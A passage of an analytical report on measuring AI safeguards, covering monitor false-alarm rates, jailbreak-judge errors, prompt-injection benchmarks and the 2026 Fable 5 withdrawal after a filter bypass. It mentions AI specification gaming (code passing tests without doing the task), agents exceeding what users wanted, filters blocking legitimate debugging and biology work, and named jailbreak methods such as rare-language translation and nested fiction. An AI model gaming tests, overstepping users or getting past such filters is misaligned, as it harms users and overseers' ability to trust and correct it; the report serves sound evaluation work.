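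The figure of 0.68 is uncertain because it depends on a difference of seven unsafe runs and four safe ones. One safe run more or less would change it by 0.17. On another set of runs that Zhang and colleagues held back for validation, the gated audit had an FPR of 24.2%.

The results also depend on the flagging rule. If three "suspicious" verdicts no longer count as an alarm, the full audit catches 61.7% of unsafe runs with 7.4% false alarms, and the gated audit catches 63.0% with 4.4%. The gated audit is then better on both measures, but it catches only one more unsafe run and wrongly flags only two fewer safe ones. Zhang and colleagues also counted an alarm whenever the auditing model's provider blocked a request because of its harmful content. These blocks account for 14 of the gated audit's 59 detections, so an operator with a different provider might catch fewer unsafe runs.

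### False alarms per action and per run

The gated audit's FPR of 5.9% is per run, while the 0.4% for Anthropic's monitor is per action. If false alarms are independent, an FPR of 0.4% per action becomes 5.8% over a run of 15 actions, so the roughly fifteenfold difference between the two figures could come almost entirely from the choice of unit.

The formula is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts. With an FPR of 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.005% per action.

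False alarms often come in clusters, because one unusual but harmless task can make many actions look suspicious. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows, without assuming independence, that the false-alarm rate per run lies between the rate per action and that rate times the number of actions, or between 0.1% and 20% in this example. An evaluator has to score whole runs to narrow that range, because testing more separate actions doesn't show how false alarms cluster within a run.

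The right unit for a false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Anthropic notes that even a rate of 0.4% per action would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. In its system, the agent is told of the refusal and usually finds another way, and the system stops for a human only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The rate per action is therefore a fair measure of delay, and the rate of these stops measures how often a human is interrupted. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, include a refusal. That figure isn't an FPR per session, because it counts correct refusals as well as false alarms.

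Detection rates also depend on what counts as one case. In the test with planted instructions, the main results treat ten attempts at the same task as one case, as if the agent might retry. Any harmless attempt among the ten can set off a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter. With false alarms limited to 5%, the text monitor caught 36% of the bad cases when a case was a single attempt, and 5% when it was ten. The samples are small (5 of 14 cases and 2 of 38), but a drop is expected. Another monitor had an AUC of 0.92 over individual attempts but caught none of the 38 bad ten-attempt cases at the same limit.

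### Tied scores

A monitor may also be unable to reach a low FPR because many cases share the same score. Suppose a language model rates runs from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to 60% of bad runs and 3% of harmless ones. An operator who flags only runs with the top score has an FPR of 3%. The only stricter option is to flag nothing, so no threshold gives an FPR of 1%, however many runs the evaluator tests.

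A plotted curve can hide this. If the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, the curve passes through a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%. The operator can reach that point only by ignoring two-thirds of the alarms at random, including two-thirds of the correct ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, she would have to ignore 29 alarms in 30 and would catch 2% of the bad runs.

The rule for setting a threshold must also allow for ties. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sets the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of harmless cases reach. If more than 1% of harmless cases share the top score, the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. Its FPR is then zero, so a dashboard that showed only the FPR would make the monitor look perfect even though it misses every harmful case.

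Developers have tried several ways to get finer scores:

- *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10, which did significantly better at low FPRs than yes-or-no verdicts.
- The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks for precise scores from 0 to 100 and discourages multiples of 5.
- *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability that the model gives to its first word, "safe" or "unsafe", and uses it as the score.

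A finer scoring scale helps only if the extra detail helps distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Adding random decimals to the scores would break every tie, but the effect would be the same as ignoring some alarms at random. To show whether ties are a problem, an evaluator can report the monitor's lowest nonzero false positive rate and the number of harmless cases that share the highest score.

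### When the model or the misbehaviour changes

A developer usually measures a monitor's tradeoff curve once and then keeps the same threshold while other things change. Shire and Kim studied the effect of replacing the underlying model. Their probes detect harmful prompts from a model's activations. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, then tested the same probes and threshold on updated versions of the model.

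| Update | AUC before and after | TPR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat version | 0.917, 0.911 | 39.6%, 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B chat version, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 73.8%, 36.5% |

In the first case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 daily false alarms to about 150,000. In the second, false alarms fell by more than 90%, but detections also fell by half. The AUC barely changed in either case. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same while many more cases cross the threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

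The developer can correct this without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold again. This brought the FPR back to about 1% in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it, but it doesn't always restore detection. For the first update in the table, the TPR ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored highly, the new threshold was so strict that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

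The TPR is harder to measure for new kinds of misbehaviour. A developer can keep measuring the FPR on ordinary traffic, because almost all of it is harmless. But to measure the TPR, she needs examples of the misbehaviour, and she may not have any of a kind she hasn't seen yet.

Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise insecure code. They then tested it on specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of solving it, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the task requires.

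| Error rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, FNR | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code, FPR | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Specification gaming in code, FNR | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| Specification gaming in code, FPR | 46.6% | 1.0% |

The monitor misses almost no cases of the first kind of misbehaviour but nine in ten of the second, so measuring only the first kind would underestimate its misses. However, the miss rate alone makes the training look more harmful than it was. Before training, the model flagged 57% of the gaming cases and 47% of the harmless ones, only slightly better than guessing. Afterwards it flagged 10% and 1%. The trained model is more useful to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, although it still misses most of the gaming.

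*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, concludes that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

Even for a monitor already in use, the miss rate depends on the type of action being tested. Anthropic's two-pass monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A test set of only obvious thefts would contain few such cases, so a curve based on it would barely measure how well the monitor handles them.

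## How far can a measured curve be trusted?

A measured curve covers only the attacks that somebody ran, unlike a differential privacy guarantee, which holds against every attacker. A weak attack always makes a system look safer than it is, but sampling error and judging mistakes can distort a curve in either direction.

### Comparing an attack with a proof

Privacy researchers can sometimes estimate how much an attack misses, because they have both a proof and an attack for the same system. In a privacy audit, an auditor attacks a system with a claimed guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that the guarantee limits the whole ROC curve, so a single measured pair of error rates outside the limit refutes the claim. As in the unlearning contest, any attack also gives a lower bound of ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) on ε.

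The same reasoning applies to μ. Suppose a designer has proved that μ is at most 1, and an auditor's attack has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1%. By the Gaussian formula, μ must be at least 0.68, so the true value lies between 0.68 and 1. The gap could mean that the attack is weak or that the proof is too cautious. If the attack had a TPR of 12% at the same FPR, μ would be at least 1.15, and either the proof or the code would contain a mistake. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) uses an audit this way to show that an algorithm did not provide the privacy its designers claimed.

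An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) calls this kind of test incomplete, because the attack may have missed a violation. Evaluators of jailbreaks and monitors are in a worse position, since they have no proof to compare with their attack results. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, the evaluator knows that some attackers can reach 5%, but not whether the best one would reach 6% or 100%.

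Auditors also have to account for chance. *Debugging Differential Privacy* describes an attack that correctly identifies one person out of N with no false positives. Its FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could add a false positive and a miss, which would make the two rates equal and reduce the bound to zero. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR, usually taken from Clopper–Pearson intervals, an exact method for estimating a proportion from a count.

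Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with Alice's record and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 50 of the first group and none of the second. With 95% confidence overall, the TPR is at least 3.7% and the FPR at most 0.37%, so ε is at least ln(10), or 2.3. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models couldn't prove an ε above 5.6. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* used 980,000 models to calculate the intervals in its audit. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) proves that auditors can instead attack many records in a single model, without assuming that results for different records are independent.

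*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors had made the mistake of trying several thresholds and reporting whichever gave the highest lower bound, which partly selects for luck. If the errors were independent, using 20 thresholds at 95% confidence each would produce at least one bound that was too high 64% of the time. The real figure is lower because thresholds on the same scores overlap heavily. In the reanalysis, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed, and correcting them reduced them by 5% to 93%. Nobody had noticed the mistake because most attacks were so weak that even their inflated bounds stayed below the limit.

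An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one half of the data and calculating the bound on the other half. Or she can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the thresholds. With twenty thresholds, the bound at each one needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% overall.

### How many cases does a rate need?

If an event has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a result of zero at 95% confidence:

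p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attackers broke 11 scenarios when the model had no safeguards and none when it ran in "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. The Decoder reported the results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The drop from 11 to zero is too large to be luck, so the safeguards do work against these attacks. But zero in 129 still leaves an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of scenarios attackers could break, and at that rate they would break two or three in every 100 similar scenarios on average. Attackers broke one scenario when the older Opus 4.8 ran in auto mode, which gives an upper limit of 3.6%, so this test can't distinguish the two models.

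The 3/n rule requires independent trials. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's July tests of computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking on succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The 0.54% rate per attempt is less precise than it looks, because one broken scenario out of 14 is compatible with a true share of breakable scenarios of up to 30%.

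The same arithmetic determines how many benign cases an evaluator needs to show that a monitor's FPR is low. The table gives approximate numbers for 95% confidence.

| False alarms in the test | To show FPR below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

A service whose agents take a million actions a day produces 30,000 benign cases in about 45 minutes. Examples of real misbehaviour are much scarcer, so the TPR is often less certain than the FPR. A monitor that catches 40 of 50 bad actions has a measured TPR of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 66% to 90%.

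### Confidence bands and extrapolation

An evaluator can calculate a 95% interval for each point on a curve, but the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is then above 5%, as with the auditors' thresholds. A 95% confidence band is wider, so that it contains the whole true curve with 95% probability.

A standard way to build such a band is to use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 1,000 benign cases, the band puts the true FPR within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one at every threshold at once. That is narrow enough near an FPR of 50% but too wide to be useful at 0.1%, where the band runs from zero to 4.4%. An evaluator who cares about low FPRs would do better to choose two or three thresholds in advance and calculate exact intervals for them, with a Bonferroni correction.

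She could also fit a smooth curve to her data and read off the TPR at FPRs she never measured, but the result can be far off. The Gaussian curve fitted to LiRA's accuracy was wrong by a factor of over a hundred. A few unusual cases are enough to cause a large error. Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal curves, with bad actions averaging three standard deviations above benign ones, except that one benign action in 5,000 belongs to an odd, harmless task and gets the maximum score. A test with 1,000 benign actions has an 82% chance of containing none of these. The evaluator would use the fitted curve to pick a threshold for an FPR of 0.001%, expecting ten false alarms in a million benign actions, but would get about 210. Raising the threshold further would hardly help, because about 200 of those false alarms have the maximum score.

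### Who decides that an attack worked?

The judge in a jailbreak test is usually another language model, and it makes both kinds of error. If a is the true success rate, the judge correctly accepts a share TPR of the successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, so

measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For one model, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the other, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. In a real case they report, two kinds of judge often mistook one type of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely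 made this mistake with other models.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%. The measured rate is then 4.9%, and four in five of the counted successes are mistakes. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The estimated true attack success rate is very sensitive to the judge's false positive rate (FPR). If the measured rate is 4.9%, the true rate is about 1% with an FPR of 4% and about 2% with an FPR of 3%. To tell those two FPRs apart, people would have to label more than a thousand failed attacks by hand.

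Repeated attempts amplify the effect of a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful and checks 100 independent answers to each request, it will count about 63% of the requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) as broken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have the same effort curve under an error-free judge, so someone would have to read the answers marked as harmful to tell the two models apart.

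*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The results, published in October, cover eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

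| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back into English. It is the strongest of the eight attacks according to two judges and the weakest according to the third. Of the 50 selected answers the researchers read from one model, 31 merely translated the request. Keyword matching accepts such answers because they contain no refusal. The Qwen3 judge's figure of 2.7% may not be the true success rate either, because nobody has checked that judge against human labels for these attacks. The classifier accepts far more translation answers than Qwen3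 does but none of the science-fiction ones, so the judges don't differ only in how strict they are.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. An informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. With one answer per request, the Qwen3 judge had counted no successes. Much of the increase from repeated sampling therefore seems real, although keyword matching and the classifier probably exaggerate it.

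Even good judges make too many errors to measure rare successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of answers already labelled by people. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. On the second set, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of those it marked as successful jailbreaks were real successes.

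The published rates imply that the JailbreakBench judge wrongly accepted 30 answers and missed 18 successes. These errors partly cancel out, so the judge would have reported a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. If attacks worked only 1% of the time, the same error rates would produce a measured rate of about 12%, while JADES would report about 5%.

These error rates may not apply elsewhere. Both sets are in English, and the second leaves out refusals, which are usually easy to judge. Each set's creators had also designed one of the six judges. JADES's designers created the first set, but JADES did best on the second as well.

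An evaluator can also use several judges and vary how many must agree. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) gave five judge models the attacks that an automated scorer had flagged as successful. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. The table shows the success rate for each number of required votes, with 15,652 attempts against each model.

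| Model | 1 vote needed | 3 votes | 4 votes | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its lead doesn't depend on how strict the panel is. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but better if three or more judges must agree. The panel never saw attacks that the first scorer had missed, so all these rates could be too low. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which could explain part of its higher rates.

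### When the attacks change

Even with thousands of cases and a perfect judge, an evaluation measures only one set of attacks. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in Anthropic's July report to 4.8% in its September report. Between the two reports, Gray Swan expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5's rate rose by almost the same factor, from 2.8% to 6.5%, so the ratio between the two models' rates changed less than either rate did.

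The safeguards changed as well as the attacks. Opus 5 ran without extra safeguards in July, but in September it had filters that could pass a request to Opus 4.8, against which attacks had succeeded more often (5.5%) in the July test. Anthropic found that this fallback made little difference for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark. It may have mattered more in the coding tests with the Shade attacker, where the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 was answering 57% of the requests. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise on the benchmark, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

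Attacks also tend to work best on the models they were written for. Anthropic therefore reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the competitions that produced the attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, but the rates cover only attacks designed for other models. An attacker who targeted Opus 5 directly would probably succeed more often, as the adaptive attackers in the earlier tests did.

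### Does a full curve reveal these errors or hide them?

A curve can make the errors easier to see. If an evaluator tested 1,000 benign cases, a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 0.1% depends on a single false alarm. Readers can see this if the evaluator marks the number of false alarms at each threshold. The 95% interval for that FPR runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, which spans more than two tenfold steps on a logarithmic axis. Franco's table similarly shows a reversal between two models that a single headline rate would have hidden. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. If such a curve rises as fast as the judge's known false positives would make it rise, an evaluator has a reason to read the answers.

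A curve can also give a false impression of precision. All its points come from the same cases, even when it is drawn through hundreds of thresholds, so a few unusual cases can shift a long stretch of the line. Logarithmic axes give the most space to the lowest FPRs, where there is the least data. A reader who searches the curve for the point where one product looks best repeats the mistake that Dorseuil and colleagues found in privacy audits.

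Confidence bands cover only sampling error. A band around Opus 5's July results would show how much they might vary with other scenarios and attacks of the same kind, but not what happens when attackers invent something new.

How useful a curve is depends on how the evaluator draws it. If she stops it at the lowest false positive rate her data support and adds an error band, readers can judge the sampling error. To show the other errors, she has to redraw the curve with a different judge and with newer attacks, and the results may differ by much more than the width of the band. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times, changing the judge moved the success rate from 100% to 50%. Sampling error for 50 requests is only about 15 percentage points in either direction.

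## How do decision-makers use these numbers?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model after researchers found a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first time the government used export controls to restrict an AI model. Both sides defended themselves in public, so we can see which measurements they cited and omitted.

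### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but adds filters and the fallback to Opus 4.8 described earlier for requests about cybersecurity or biology. Only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use Mythos 5.

At launch, Anthropic described the filters' robustness mainly by how long outsiders had tried to break them. They had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn a reward for doing so, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. CNAS, citing the model's system card, adds that the institute had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agentic work within days. The 1,000 hours were therefore a poor guide to what a different attacker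 could do.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the government. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

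The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about the "unacceptable risk of diversion" of a product to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. That phrase sets no numerical limit. Six days later, four members of Congress asked the department how it had reached its decision (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the evidentiary thresholds, the technical evaluations and the reports of any test attacks, and asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

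Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. His reported testimony includes no success rate or error rate.

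By then the dispute was over. The department had let Mythos 5 return on 26 June to a limited group of US companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter.

### One jailbreak, two definitions of success

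The two sides disagreed more about what the jailbreak achieved than about how often it worked. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Their evidence is one success, which is a single point on an effort curve, and neither side has published how much effort it took.

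Anthropic argued that the success was harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some much less capable ones, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

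This is the judging problem from the previous section, with much more at stake. The attack succeeded if success means getting any answer the filters should have blocked, but Anthropic's tests suggest it failed if success means getting help that isn't available elsewhere. A more precise success rate wouldn't have settled the argument, because the two sides would have counted different things.

Anthropic also objected to the standard in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases across the industry. Probably no current model could meet a standard of zero successes at every level of effort. But an official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. The expected cost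 formula implies that a success rate that is tolerable for a weak model may be intolerable for one that can do far more damage. Neither side published an estimate of that damage.

Trust also mattered. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to The Next Web (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. If officials acted partly because they thought Anthropic wasn't taking them seriously, better robustness figures might not have changed the outcome.

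### What "over 99%" leaves out

Anthropic says that the new filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is a TPR for one technique. The announcement doesn't include the number of tests, the rate for the old filters or the rate for variations on the technique. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also announced that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how often. Suppose users make a million coding requests, and 100 of those requests use the technique. The figures below are invented, but every row is consistent with the announcement.

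| FPR | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Anthropic explained the tradeoff in words and diagrams. It sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On a tradeoff curve, this means choosing a point with a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. The diagrams show the direction of this choice but give no rates, so customers can't tell how many more harmless requests the filters block for each additional harmful one they catch.

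We can't tell what part the 99% figure played in the government's decision to lift the controls. In a post on X, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists commitments to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, but no maximum error rate.

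Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary, not a published test report. This assessment also makes the episode harder to interpret, because Amazon's researchers had got past the old safeguards.

### What the filters did to legitimate work

Some rates for legitimate users are available from before the withdrawal, but each uses a different unit.

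| What was counted | Share passed to Opus 4.8 or refused |
|---|---|
| All user sessions | less than 5% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks | 20.9% |

The first figure is Anthropic's. The second comes from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, and covers a set of very hard academic questions. The third comes from Verdent, a coding-tool vendor, which attributes it to Anthropic's system card. The last two are close to false positive rates because people answering exam questions or doing benchmark tasks aren't attackers, although Anthropic blocks some ambiguous topics on purpose. The figure for sessions mixes correct and false alarms. It also includes users who never ask about code or biology, so a programmer can learn little from it about her own work.

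The best evidence for the period after Fable 5's return is indirect. Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, tested both versions and published the scores in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Type of task | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from a system's operating data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

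Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter. This fits the pattern, since Anthropic said the filter would affect debugging, among other activities. The losses were very uneven, so a team that mostly debugs software would have lost a lot, while a consultancy might have noticed nothing.

Readers can't work out the false positive rate from these scores. A fall of 19 percentage points could occur because a few tasks were rerouted and nearly all of them failed, or because many were rerouted and did slightly worse. The chance of a wrongful block also grows with the number of requests in a task. If a debugging task takes 50 requests and blocks are independent, a false positive rate of about 0.4% per request would interrupt nearly a fifth of tasks.

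*Fable’s Return and Fallout* also mentions user reports that the model was blocking basic biology questions. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Like the fifteenfold cut in false positives for browser agents, this is a relative figure, so a biology student can't tell from it how often the filter still blocks her questions.

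The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the filter got better. A developer can cut false positives by building a better filter or by raising the threshold, which also causes more misses. Anthropic says it rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful requests, so at least part of the gain probably came from a better filter. To confirm this, a reader would need the miss rates before and after the update.

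### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic blamed some of the uncertainty on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which it had been working with partners. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
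- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is higher when an attacker needs less effort and skill to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The third axis roughly summarizes an effort curve. Anthropic's outline scored techniques low if they needed many retries and high if they worked on the first or second attempt.

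Adding the four scores into a single number loses information. A jailbreak that gives experts serious help but takes months to find could have the same total as a widely known one that gives modest help. A developer might have time to fix the first quietly but would have to act on the second at once. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise the final level above the calculated one, though never lower it. Readers would still learn more from the four scores than from the level alone.

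The score also depends on when reviewers assign it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would automatically score level 0.

If Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is right, that jailbreak would also have rated at or near level 0. Officials who believed it exposed Mythos's full abilities would have rated it much higher. So a common scale helps only if both sides trust whoever does the testing. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. CNAS also proposes four similar axes but no formula for combining them.

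Neither scale includes the harm a fix does to legitimate users. That is reasonable for a measure of the attack, but an official deciding how to respond also needs to know how much useful work a stricter filter would block. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for published criteria, including the severity level that separates a fixable bug from a national security emergency.

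### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Developers also make threshold decisions before they release a model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure. A company names a serious risk, sets a capability threshold and tests whether the model has reached it. If the model has reached the threshold and could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards.

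We can think of a test that decides which models need safeguards as a detector that sorts whole models instead of single actions. A false positive is a harmless model that gets unnecessary safeguards, and a false negative is a dangerous model that goes without them. But a company can't measure these error rates as it would for a monitor, because it doesn't have hundreds of models already known to be dangerous or safe. It has to argue from the content of the test that a high score means danger.

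Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.1 shows how weak that argument can be. The company tested a "helpful-only" variant, a version without the usual training to refuse, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The variant scored in the range of a threshold for manipulating people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and used simulated people.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A stricter threshold can't fix this, just as it can't fix a monitor that gives its top score to too many cases. Using simulated people raises a separate doubt, because a model may be better or worse at persuading a simulation than a person. Running the same test more times would narrow the error bars but wouldn't resolve either problem.

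Anthropic may well be right that the score proves little. But if a company can set aside a score above the threshold by criticising the test, the threshold doesn't constrain it much. The criticism would be more convincing if the company had said in advance which result it would treat as conclusive, and were equally sceptical of a reassuring score on the same test.

### What buyers can compare

Companies choosing between models have to work with what each developer publishes. Anthropic breaks down its prompt injection rates by setting and number of attempts. OpenAI has reported a single robustness score of 0.963 for connectors, which link a model to outside services such as e-mail. If that score is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7% succeeded. After 15 attempts per target, the share of targets breached at least once could range from 3.7%, if the same targets fail every time, to 43%, if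 each attempt has an independent 3.7% chance of success.

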